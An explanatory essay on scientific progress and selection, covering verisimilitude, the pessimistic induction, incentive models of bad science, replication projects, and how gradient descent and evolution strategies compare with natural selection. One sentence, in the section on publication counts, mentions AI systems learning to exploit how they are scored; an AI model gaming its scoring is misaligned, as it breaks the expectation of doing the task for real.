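Most scientists would say that Newton's theory of motion is false but closer to the truth than Aristotle's. In the early 1960s, Popper tried to define this closeness, which he called verisimilitude. Some of a theory's consequences may be true and others false. According to Popper, theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if B has all of A's true consequences, A has all of B's false ones, and B either has a true consequence that A lacks or lacks a false one that A has.

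In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this condition when compared with another false theory. Two facts can help illustrate the proof: the solar system has eight planets, and Mars has two moons.

- **Adding a truth.** Theory A says that there are nine planets. Theory B says this too, and adds that Mars has two moons. B now has a new false consequence, "there are nine planets and Mars has two moons", which does not follow from A.
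- **Removing an error.** Theory A says that there are nine planets and that Mars has three moons. Theory B says only that there are nine planets. But "either there are not nine planets, or Mars has three moons" follows from A, and it is true because there are not nine planets. It doesn't follow from B, so B has lost a truth.

The same method works whenever B is false. Joining any truth B gains over A to one of B's errors with "and" gives a new error, which follows from B but not from A. If B drops one of A's errors but keeps another, then "either the kept error is false, or the dropped one is true" is a truth that follows from A but not from B.

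The obvious alternative, counting how many things a theory gets right, gives different results depending on how one describes those things. In Miller's example, the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather contains one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather contains three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The real weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast gets all three wrong, while the second gets only the temperature wrong.

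One can reply that rain is a real feature of the weather and being Minnesotan is not. That seems right, but then we have to know which features are real before we can measure closeness to the truth, and rival theories may disagree about which features are real. This difficulty is serious for whole theories but much less so for a single measured quantity, such as the speed of light, where everyone agrees on what to compare.

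Another reason Kuhn doubted such comparisons is that words like "mass" change their meaning in a revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Newton and Einstein may both have been talking about mass even though they understood it differently. But this reply doesn't help when a theory's central term refers to nothing.

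### Successful theories that were false

Larry Laudan collected examples of this kind in a 1981 paper against "convergent realism", the view that successful theories are approximately true and getting closer to the truth. His dozen examples include the crystalline spheres that supposedly carried the planets, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were said to give off), caloric (a fluid once thought to be heat) and the ether. All of these theories had some success, and scientists have since rejected them. The argument that scientists will probably reject today's successful theories too is called the pessimistic induction.

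Realists answer that the list uses too low a standard of success. Humoral medicine, for example, predicted little that doctors did not already know. Most of the examples no longer count if a successful theory must have made surprising and precise predictions. The induction also treats old and current theories alike, although current ones have passed far more tests than phlogiston theory did.

At least one example meets the stricter standard. In the 1810s, Augustin Fresnel developed a theory of light as waves, which he took to be waves in the ether. Siméon Poisson, who did not believe the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

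Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* focuses on the theories that scientists had not thought of, rather than the ones they held. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that it often was not. Darwin, for example, thought that all parts of the body send particles to the reproductive cells. He does not seem to have considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same hereditary material, as August Weismann later proposed.

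Hull had conceded that scientists think of only a few of the theories that fit their observations, and selection cannot keep a variant nobody has produced. Stanford's argument is stronger against the claim that science has reached the truth than against the claim that it is getting closer. Scientists who choose the better of two bad theories still make progress, but they may stop at the best theory they can imagine, even though the laws of nature are fixed and the tests are fair.

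### Fresnel's equations

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed a way to accept both the success of such theories and the failure of their pictures of the world. He called it structural realism, and his main example was Fresnel's account of what happens when light meets glass. Part of the light bounces off and the rest bends as it enters. If i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues, both measured from a line at right angles to the surface, Fresnel's equations for the reflected light are, apart from signs:

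R₁/I₁ = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

R₂/I₂ = sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

I and R are the amplitudes of the arriving and reflected waves. The first equation applies to vibrations in the plane that contains the two rays, and the second to vibrations at right angles to it. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees and the ratios R/I are 0.092 and 0.303. Brightness is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the glass reflects about 0.8 per cent of the first kind of light and 9.2 per cent of the second.

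Fresnel derived these equations by supposing that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. The same equations follow from Maxwell's theory, which describes light as an oscillating electric field and does not require an elastic ether. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the relations that the equations describe. This is close to Weinberg's distinction between the hard and soft parts of a theory.

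Worrall acknowledged that equations do not usually survive unchanged. More often, the old ones survive as approximations. At one hundredth of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a momentum that is only 0.005 per cent too low, but at nine tenths of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times the value the formula gives. Structural realism is also less helpful for theories that contain few equations, including many in biology.

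A more serious worry is that we are relying on hindsight, since Maxwell's theory now shows us which parts of Fresnel's were right. Fresnel's contemporaries could hardly imagine waves without something that waved, and would probably have counted the ether among the parts most likely to last. Kuhn could add that the surviving equations are just the puzzle solutions he expected later theories to preserve.

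### What would count as evidence of convergence?

The simplest evidence of a fixed goal would be corrections that get smaller over time. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light as about 313,000 kilometres per second, a little over 4 per cent too high. Léon Foucault's figure in 1862 was 0.6 per cent too low, and Albert Michelson's in 1926 was within about 4 kilometres per second of the modern value.

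Shrinking corrections do not guarantee that a limit exists. If each correction is half the size of the one before, all future corrections add up to no more than the latest one. But if they shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without bound. Nobody can observe future corrections, so the pattern of past corrections supports convergence without proving it.

Agreement can also come from scientists influencing one another. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin. Several measurements of the period had agreed on a figure that was too low.

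Agreement between very different methods is therefore better evidence. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, based on the jiggling of tiny particles in water, radioactive decay, the blue of the sky and other phenomena. The estimates roughly agreed. The methods have few errors in common, so their agreement would be a strange coincidence if molecules did not exist.

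Realists could answer the worry about hindsight by predicting which parts of a current theory will last. If the parts they chose survived the next revolution more often than the rest, that would be evidence that scientists can recognise what they have got right. If new theories often overturned old equations within the range where experiments had confirmed them, that would count against convergence.

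Kuhn argued that successive theories show no direction in what they say exists, but his argument rests mainly on the most fundamental theories of space, motion and matter. Elsewhere, scientists' conclusions about what exists seem steadier. Since Perrin, physicists have changed their minds several times about what atoms are made of, but they have not gone back to doubting that atoms exist, and biologists have not gone back to doubting that blood circulates.

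## Does competition for credit favour true results?

A fixed goal affects science only if scientists reward work that gets closer to it. According to Hull, scientists give credit for work they can use. He thought this was enough to make self-interested people produce mostly reliable results.

### Credit, support and punishment

In Hull's account, scientists want others to accept their ideas and to credit them for those ideas. He calls a scientist's success at this "conceptual inclusive fitness". In biology, an organism's inclusive fitness depends on the copies of its genes that it and its relatives pass on. In science, students take the place of relatives because they are likely to pass on their supervisor's ideas to the next generation.

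Scientists need each other's results to get their own accepted. A chemist with a surprising claim will be more convincing if she shows that it rests on established work, but citing that work makes her own look less original. Hull thinks this trade-off explains why scientists often give credit even to close competitors. It also explains some of the exceptions. A graduate student's support is worth little in the short run, so scientists have less reason to credit students. They gain nothing by leaving out a famous author, because everyone knows whose idea it was.

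Scientists do not have time to check every finding. Hull says that they usually adopt a finding without testing it if it supports their own research, and test the findings that threaten their research. He thinks this works well because the careers of a scientist's opponents do not suffer if she is wrong.

Finally, scientists punish publishing faulty work much more severely than failing to give credit. Hull calls the first "lying", even when it is due to carelessness, and the second "stealing". They do this because lying hurts everyone who relies on the false result, while stealing hurts only the person who did the work, since the result is just as useful to others. Hull thinks the harsher punishment is why lying is rarer. Few of the psychologist Cyril Burt's colleagues minded when they thought he had merely taken credit for his assistants' work. They became anxious when it began to appear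 that he had invented both the assistants and their research, because they had used his results in their own papers.

Griffiths compares this arrangement to a market in which credit replaces profit. Hull argues that appeals to the common good have never worked as well. The French Academy tried having its members work in relative anonymity, but by 1699 its constitution expected each of them to improve himself as well as enrich the academy.

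### Fifty cases in 20,000 projects

Hull supports his claim that lying is rare with a figure from William Raub, an official at the US National Institutes of Health. In 1985 Raub reported that the institutes had detected 50 cases of serious fraud among 20,000 projects they had funded over five years, or one in 400. Most involved things like sloppy record-keeping, and the rest were outright falsification.

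Raub's figure is weak evidence because it includes only detected fraud. If the institutes had caught one case in twenty, the real rate would have been 5 per cent. Hull acknowledges that scientists might be extremely good at covering up fraud, and the figure cannot rule this out. Comparing science with other professions doesn't help much either, since the amount of fraud detected depends partly on how hard people look.

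Even when the data are available, it can be hard to tell fraud from error. Gregor Mendel's results from breeding peas fit his theory better than they should. Hull doubts that we will ever know whether Mendel adjusted them or unconsciously sorted borderline cases in his favour.

Organised fraud is a different problem. Paper mills are businesses that sell ready-made papers, often with invented data, to people who need publications for their careers. The buyer can list the paper on a CV even if nobody reads it. Hull's punishment depends on users who suffer from a false result, so it may have little effect on a paper that nobody uses.

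Citations are open to similar abuse. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe a demonstration in which researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations of their own work and posted them on a university server. After Google indexed the papers, the researchers' scores on the h-index, a common measure of how often a scientist's work is cited, rose dramatically.

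### Credit without curiosity

Sterelny doubted that competition for credit was enough to favour true results, even without organised fraud. As Griffiths presents the objection, scientists who cared only about their careers might produce theories as ineffective as the fraudulent medicines that an unregulated drug market would offer.

Hull has a partial answer. Patients buy useless medicines because they can't easily tell whether a medicine works, whereas scientists are experts who need the results they use to be right. This argument is convincing when others soon build on a result and their experiments fail if it is false, but less so when few people build on it or when a failed experiment could have many other causes.

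The French Academy's experience suggests that goodwill is not enough without credit. This does not answer Sterelny's question, which was about credit without goodwill. Hull also concedes that competition may have become so fierce in some areas that the usual checks are breaking down, and he calls biomedical research "the best example of science at its worst".

### How methods can get worse when nobody cheats

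Smaldino and McElreath make the opposite assumption about scientists' motives. Everyone in their model has the utmost integrity, but research still gets worse.

Smaldino and McElreath apply the idea of selection to research methods. Methods vary, and students learn them from their supervisors. Scientists who publish more are more likely to get jobs and train students of their own, so methods that lead to more publications spread, whatever scientists' reasons for adopting them. The competition can be intense. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, who had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

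The model has 100 laboratories, each with three traits. Its power, W, is its chance of detecting an effect that is real. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and measures how rigorous its work is. Its replication rate is the proportion of its studies that repeat published ones. Greater effort means fewer false positives (reports of effects that do not exist), but it also means slower work:

False-positive rate = W / [1 + (1 − W)e]

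Chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only if they are positive. In the main simulations, laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. These settings imply the following output over 1,000 periods if a laboratory tests only new hypotheses:

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True findings published | False findings published |
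|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 50 | 28 |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 61 | 138 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 80 | 600 |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It even publishes more true findings, because it works faster, but readers cannot tell them from the 600 false ones.

In each period, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its traits, occasionally with a small random change. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell and false findings became more common. When they held effort constant and let power evolve, laboratories ended up reporting that every hypothesis was true. Carelessness spreads in the model because careful laboratories are less likely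 to be copied, without any laboratory deciding to be careless.

The number of publications is a proxy for good research, and selection favours whatever raises that number, much as some AI systems learn to exploit the way they are scored.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. Incentives could well explain why it persisted, but the model predicts that methods will keep getting worse, and average power stayed about the same.

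Another model may fit this better. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility of the biomedical scientific process as a whole* (2018) reports that Higginson and Munafò found that researchers do best for their careers by spending most of their effort on novel results and running small studies with a power of 10 to 40 per cent. If they are right, we would expect power to remain stable at a low level.

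### Punishing false results

Hull could object that scientists punish colleagues whose results turn out to be wrong. Smaldino and McElreath modelled a harsh version of this, in which a laboratory loses 100 times what it gained from a publication if the result fails to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly.

Replication can make careful laboratories more successful on average than careless ones. But some careless laboratories escape detection by luck, and because they publish so much, they become the most successful. In the model, the next generation copies the top performers, so careless laboratories can be copied even when careful ones do better on average.

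Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, tested the model by reprogramming it from its written description. The programmer avoided looking at the original code until the new version was finished. The two versions' results agreed except when the replication rate could evolve. The original program had always used the starting rate of 1 per cent, whatever rate a laboratory had inherited.

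In the corrected model, laboratories at first turn to replication, because journals accept every replication but only positive new findings. The replication rate reaches nearly 100 per cent after about 730,000 periods. But the replications are increasingly careless, and eventually effort is so low that most new hypotheses give positive results. These earn more credit than replications, so replication declines. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the mistake in a correction (2023), and the main conclusion still held.

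This was the kind of self-correction Hull described, but it took more than six years. Someone also had to rebuild the whole model, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple review of the code would have caught the error.

The model also leaves out much of what Hull thought kept scientists honest. In Hull's account, scientists test the studies that threaten their own work, but the model's laboratories choose which studies to replicate at random. The laboratories also gain nothing by building on true results, because every new hypothesis has the same one-in-ten chance of being true.

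Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this last assumption. In their model, a laboratory can also use effort to find better hypotheses, for example by developing theory or studying earlier research. The chance that a hypothesis is true is

P(T) = [b₀ + b₁(e − 1)] / e

where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ the chance that a laboratory approaches as effort grows. If b₀ is 1 per cent and b₁ is 25 per cent, an effort of 10 raises the chance to about 23 per cent.

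With these values, effort rose and false positives became rare, even without replication. Effort fell to its minimum when all hypotheses had a 1 per cent chance of being true, and also when all had a 25 per cent chance. Good hypotheses therefore helped only when laboratories had to work for them. In that case, a laboratory that cut its effort slightly would choose worse hypotheses but still test them fairly strictly, so it would have fewer positive results to publish.

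However, the bad outcome is always possible in Stewart and Plotkin's model. If effort starts too low, it keeps falling. Without replication, the good outcome also requires reliable tests. For the values above, a laboratory must be able to achieve a false-positive rate of 8 per cent or less.

The result also depends on treating effort as a single trait, so a laboratory in this model cannot choose its hypotheses carefully but test them carelessly. If it could, it would publish even more, and selection would presumably favour careless testing again.

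### What happens when researchers repeat studies

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. The 270 contributors used the original materials where they could and asked the original authors to review their plans. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had statistically significant results, which would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36 per cent of the replications did, and the average effect was about half its original size.

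*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), a much broader project, found a similar problem in other fields. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size. The replications reproduced the original pattern with statistical significance for 55.1 per cent of the claims, or 49.3 per cent when each paper is counted once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

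The rate was 49 per cent for psychology alone, but this doesn't mean that psychology had improved since 2008, because the two projects drew on different journals and selected papers differently. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) reports that only 28 per cent of the studies replicated.

These percentages do not measure the share of published findings that are true. A replication can fail because circumstances have changed since the original study, or succeed because it repeats the original's mistake. If researchers replicate only positive findings, some decline in the results is also inevitable, because luck will have exaggerated some of the originals. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of judging success and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A reanalysis of their data, *Evaluation of replication success* (September 2026), found that one original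 study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. When it combined the two studies in each pair and corrected for possible bias in the original, it found evidence of some effect in 59.2 to 81.3 per cent of the pairs, depending on the method.

Still, journals had published these claims and their authors had received credit for them. Hull would expect the authors to lose credit for the false claims once others tried to use them. This probably happens less often than he thought, at least in psychology. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1 per cent of psychological research is ever replicated, and note that scholars often cite discredited findings without realising it.

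### Changing what earns credit

One reform is to stop rewarding scientists for positive results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan of a study before the researchers carry it out and agrees to publish the study whatever the result, as long as they follow the plan. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study by Allen and Mehler that found far more negative results in registered reports than in the general literature.

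This could remove most of the advantage of careless work. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the least careful laboratory completes 1,000 studies while the most careful one completes 625. If every study led to an equally valuable publication, the least careful laboratory would publish only 1.6 times as many papers as the most careful one, instead of almost nine times as many. Reviewers could reduce the remaining advantage by rejecting careless plans.

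Allen and Mehler's finding is good evidence that registered reports allow negative results to be published. It is weaker evidence that results in this format are more often true, since researchers may choose it for hypotheses they already doubt. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication rates between papers from 2009 and 2018, but registered reports were still rare in those years.

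Making data public should at least make mistakes easier to find, although recent checks suggest that finding them is still difficult. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams tried to get the same results from the existing data. They fully succeeded for 58.2 per cent of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but for only 28.4 per cent when they started from the raw data. The main difficulty was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude.

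Competent analysts can disagree about the same data. UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* (2026) describes a project in which 457 researchers reanalysed 100 published studies. About 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but all five analysts of a study agreed with it in only 34 per cent of cases. A scientist whose career depends on a positive result may therefore be able to find one by choosing among reasonable methods, without inventing anything.

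Smaldino and McElreath warn against relying on harsher punishment, because even careful research sometimes fails to replicate. They would rather change how institutions choose whom to hire and fund. But judging the quality of research takes time and expertise, while a busy committee can count publications in minutes.

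## Does gradient descent have an external goal?

Unlike a committee that counts publications, which may never write down its standard, the developers of an AI system must choose a formula, the loss function, before training starts. A program then applies it at every step. Training therefore seems to be the clearest case of an external goal so far, although the goal controls the result less than one might expect, because gradient descent uses the formula only to calculate which small changes to the current model would reduce the loss.

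### Two starts, two results

With a single parameter x, each step of gradient descent is

new x = x − η f′(x)

Here f is the loss function, f′(x) is its slope at the current x, and η is the step size, a small number that the developer chooses. If the loss rises to the right, the slope is positive and x moves left. A language model has billions of parameters, and the program changes all of them at once, using a separate slope for each.

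The function f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x has slope 4x³ − 8x + 1. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent starting at x = 1, where the slope is −3, first moves 0.15 to the right. Starting at x = −1, where the slope is 5, it first moves 0.25 to the left.

| Steps taken | x, starting from 1 | Loss | x, starting from −1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | −2.39 | −1.25 | −5.06 |
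| 2 | 1.26 | −2.57 | −1.41 | −5.41 |
| 3 | 1.31 | −2.61 | −1.46 | −5.44 |
| Many | 1.35 | −2.62 | −1.47 | −5.44 |

Both runs lower the loss at every step, but the first ends in a much shallower dip. To reach the deeper one, it would have to climb over a hump whose top is near x = 0.126, and gradient descent with small steps never climbs. A run that starts at 0.13 ends in the shallow dip, while one that starts at 0.12 ends in the deep one. This is Wright's problem of low peaks, with dips in place of peaks. The loss is a fixed, external standard, but because every step is local, where a run ends depends on where it starts.

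### What the formula sets in advance

The weasel program's code contains the sentence that the program ends with, whereas the code for the example above contains a formula but not the number −1.47. People set a low loss as the goal in advance, but they don't specify the model that achieves it. The program needs only the slope of the loss, so it doesn't have to calculate the loss itself.

Training a language model is a little closer to the weasel program than this suggests. In the first and longest stage, the training program hides the next word of a text, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. A probability of 1 per cent gives a loss of 4.6, and 50 per cent gives 0.69. The text therefore supplies the right answer for each prediction, much as the target phrase did for each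 of the weasel's 28 characters, but it doesn't supply the right value for any of the model's parameters.

Gradient descent therefore has an external goal, unlike the fish in the unchanging lake. But that goal is a low score, which many different models may reach, and this doesn't settle whether any of those models itself pursues a low score.

### The breeder's version

People set external goals for selection long before they had computers. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection in many fields, mentions people who select for bigger tomatoes and cows that give more milk. In the twentieth century, according to Rose and Garland (2009), the animal breeder Jay Lush used Fisher's theory of how quantitative traits are inherited to design breeding programmes.

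The basic formula is R = h²S, where R is the improvement in the next generation, h² is the share of the herd's variation due to genes with additive effects, and S is the difference between the chosen parents and the herd. If a herd averages 8,000 litres of milk a year, the chosen parents average 9,000 and h² is 0.3, their offspring should average about 8,300. Breeders have to estimate a bull's value for milk yield from his female relatives. The breeder doesn't need to know what a cow that gives 12,000 litres would look like. Like gradient descent, she applies an external goal and takes one local step at a time.

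A breeder can only choose among the animals she has. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter, so it can make a change that didn't appear in any earlier version of the model. But a breeder sees the whole animal. If her best milkers are going lame, she can stop breeding from them, even if she had never thought about lameness before. Gradient descent can't correct a problem like this if the designers left it out of the loss function.

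Breeders also predict which pairings will work. This may be why *Optimisation*, a blog post that contrasts selection with prediction, describes dog breeding as a mix of the two. The post classes gradient descent as selection, which is more controversial.

### Is it selection at all?

Hull did not want his definition of selection to cover balls rolling down slopes. Gradient descent is an awkward case because, with very small steps, it follows the path of a ball sinking down a slope through thick syrup.

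A reader of *Optimisation* objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and no competition. Another replied that it could be seen as a competition among all the possible next small steps, with the slope determining the winner. By that reasoning, a ball rolling downhill also selects its path. This stretches the word "competition" too far, because the steps not taken never exist, so nothing tests them and nothing copies the winner.

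Other parts of AI development fit Hull's definition better. Developers often train several versions of a model, keep the best and build the next one from it. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tried four step sizes for one training method and three settings for another before choosing which to use. If later models start from the winner, the process has variation, competition and copying.

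Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to a question and a program gives each one a reward. Gradient descent then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The answers vary, and they become more or less common because of their rewards. This resembles operant learning, which *A general account of selection* counted as selection. Anyone who accepts that should probably count reinforcement learning as selection too, even though the parameters still move like the ball.

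### Selection that follows a slope

Hull's definition concerns the kinds of things that take part in a process. Selection and gradient descent can also be compared by the changes they make, which are nearly the same under some conditions.

The geneticist Russell Lande described the evolution of a trait's average by an equation that looks much like the update rule:

change in average trait = heritable variance × slope of log fitness

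The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the population's mean fitness rises as the average trait increases. Heritable variance takes the place of the step size. A developer chooses the step size, but the variance is whatever mutation and earlier selection have left in the population.

With several traits, the heritable variance becomes a table that also records which traits vary together. Suppose that a breeder selects only for milk, and that cows with genes for more milk tend to be less fertile. In suitable units, let the heritable variance of milk be 0.5, its covariance with fertility −0.2 and the slope for milk 0.4. Milk then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while fertility falls by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Plain gradient descent would not have changed fertility, because its slope is zero. This is one reason populations usually don't take the steepest route.

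The match also appears in a single lineage. Imagine a microbe with one heritable number, x. It divides into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one of them survives. The mutant's x is 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower with equal probability, and its chance of survival is 1/(1 + e^(−A)), where A is how much lower its loss is than the copy's. With the loss function above and a parent at x = 1, a mutant at 1.1 has a 57 per cent chance of surviving and a mutant at 0.9 has a 42 per cent chance. The average step is 0.0073 to the right. From x = −1, it is 0.0122 to the left. These steps are almost exactly proportional to the slopes of the loss at those two points, −3 and 5, so on average the lineage carries out gradient descent with a step size of about 0.0024.

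Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar result for simulated lineages, which climb the slope of log fitness with some added noise. Results like these rest on strong assumptions:

- The fitness function is fixed and does not depend on which other types are present.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers whose length never changes.
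- Mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction.
- Each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one arrives, and lineages do not exchange genes. (Thorough mixing of genes can replace this assumption.)

None of these is quite true of living things. Without the first, a population's fitness can keep falling, as it did with the cooperators. If mutations favour one direction, the lineage drifts that way even where fitness is level.

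Showing that selection follows the slope on average may also tell us little about selection in particular. A search that tries only nearby points and has no preferred direction of its own can get a direction only from the slope, so almost any such search will do the same.

Gradient descent and evolution also differ in their noise. Developers usually estimate the slope from a random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. If every example pushes two parameters up together or down together, each step moves them together. Mutations that were equally likely in every direction would move them independently. Traits in real populations also vary together, as in Lande's table, but that pattern comes from genetics rather than a set of training examples. A large mutation could also carry the microbe from one dip to the other, even though the slope at the bottom of the first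 dip contains no information about the second.

Despite these differences, the two processes are similar enough to support the claim that both are local and lack foresight, but the similarity is a poor basis for predicting which of several good solutions a training run will find.

### Frank's derivation

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives the most general version of the match. Frank begins with the covariance term of the Price equation, which gives the effect of some types reproducing more than others. This covariance equals the slope of a straight line fitted to predict fitness from a trait, times the variance of the trait. That is already close to Lande's equation. Frank then shrinks the population around its average to a single point, where the slope of the fitted line becomes the ordinary slope.

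His general formula for a change in parameters is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ is the list of parameters, f is the list of slopes, M says how far to move for a given slope, b is a bias such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection M is the table of variances and covariances. In plain gradient descent it is just the step size. Adam, a popular training method, has a different step size for each parameter, which it adjusts as training goes on, and adds momentum.

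As the population shrinks to a point, its variance shrinks to zero, so M has to come from somewhere else. The last step of the derivation therefore removes the competing variants that Hull's definition requires. Frank calls his law a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It shows that selection and gradient descent share a mathematical form, and a critic who thinks that gradient descent is not selection can accept the whole law.

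The shared form helps explain why training can guarantee improvement when Fisher's theorem could not. In Frank's scheme, the gain from one small step of gradient descent is the step size times the square of the slope. At x = 1 this is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The loss falls by only 0.39, because the slope flattens along the way. In the cooperators example, selection produced a gain, but changing conditions more than cancelled it. A fixed loss function does not change in this way, so the loss falls as long as the steps are small. (A step size of 0.5 would move x from 1 to 2.5, where the loss is about 16.6.) This is close to the theorem Price wanted, about increase measured by a fixed standard.

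### Training by evolution strategies

Engineers can also train a model without calculating slopes, by using random variation. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, did this with language models that had billions of parameters and had already gone through ordinary training. In their method, which belongs to a family called evolution strategies, a program repeats four steps:

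1. It makes a number of copies of the model, often only 30, and adds small random changes to every parameter of each copy.
2. It gives each copy the same problems and records its reward.
3. It works out how far each copy's reward is above or below the group's average.
4. It moves the original model towards the changes in the better copies and away from those in the worse ones, then discards all the copies.

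Evolution strategies have the population that gradient descent lacks. But in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a model could keep improving even while every copy in the population was worse than the model it came from, which natural selection could not do. This lasted for much of a training run. It happened in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on small Sudoku puzzles and on arithmetic puzzles, and in a network with only 60,000 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

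A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose a random change is so large that it makes a copy of the model 8 points worse in any direction, and the direction then adds or subtracts 2 points. One copy ends up 6 points below the original, and the copy with the opposite change ends up 10 below. Neither is worth keeping, but the first change was in the right direction. If the damage grows with the square of the distance and the benefit grows in proportion to it, a step one tenth as long in that direction gains 0.2 points and loses 0.08 points, so the model improves by 0.12.

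The damage is about equal in all directions because random changes to billions of parameters all have nearly the same total size. When Dailey and colleagues made the random changes smaller, more of the copies performed better than the original, but the model learned more slowly because noise obscured the useful differences. Applying a scaled-down version of only the best of the 30 copies' changes also worked less well than the weighted average. Averaging preserves what the good directions have in common, while the rest partly cancels out.

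The earliest evolution strategies, in the 1960s, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one, which is selection. If all the mutants in a population of bacteria are worse than their parent, selection can only preserve the parent. In the newer method, the copies compete for influence over the next model, but none survives, not even the best. The newer method therefore seems closer to sampling the area around the current model than to selecting the best copies.

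Evolution strategies also have a slightly different objective from ordinary gradient descent. As *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains, their objective is to raise the average reward of the randomly changed copies. The difference can matter a great deal. If x varies at random around its current value with a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of the loss function above has only one dip, near x = −0.90. A search that starts from x = 1 and moves downhill on this average would cross the hump that stopped gradient descent, and could then find the deepest point by reducing the noise.

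### What changes in practice

Hoy and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model and four tasks. When they trained on one task at a time, 300 rounds of evolution strategies gave slightly better results than GRPO on each. In the arithmetic task, for example, accuracy rose from 20.5 to 78.6 per cent with evolution strategies and to 74.5 per cent with GRPO.

But the two methods changed the parameters very differently. After 100 rounds on the first task, evolution strategies had moved the model 87 times as far as GRPO had, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all parameters. The two changes were also almost at right angles, so they had practically no direction in common.

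Most of the extra distance was a random walk. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that in a space with billions of dimensions, a random change is almost always nearly at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss. Averaging 30 such changes leaves a small useful part and a much larger useless one. Hoy and colleagues calculate that the useless part should move the model about α√(Td/N), where α is the step size, T the number of rounds, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and both match the distances they measured. Biologists would call this drift among equally fit variants.

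Changes that make no difference to one task may still affect others. After the model was trained on the four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, its score rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that evolution strategies made a model lose earlier skills, and attributes the loss to the large changes in parameters.

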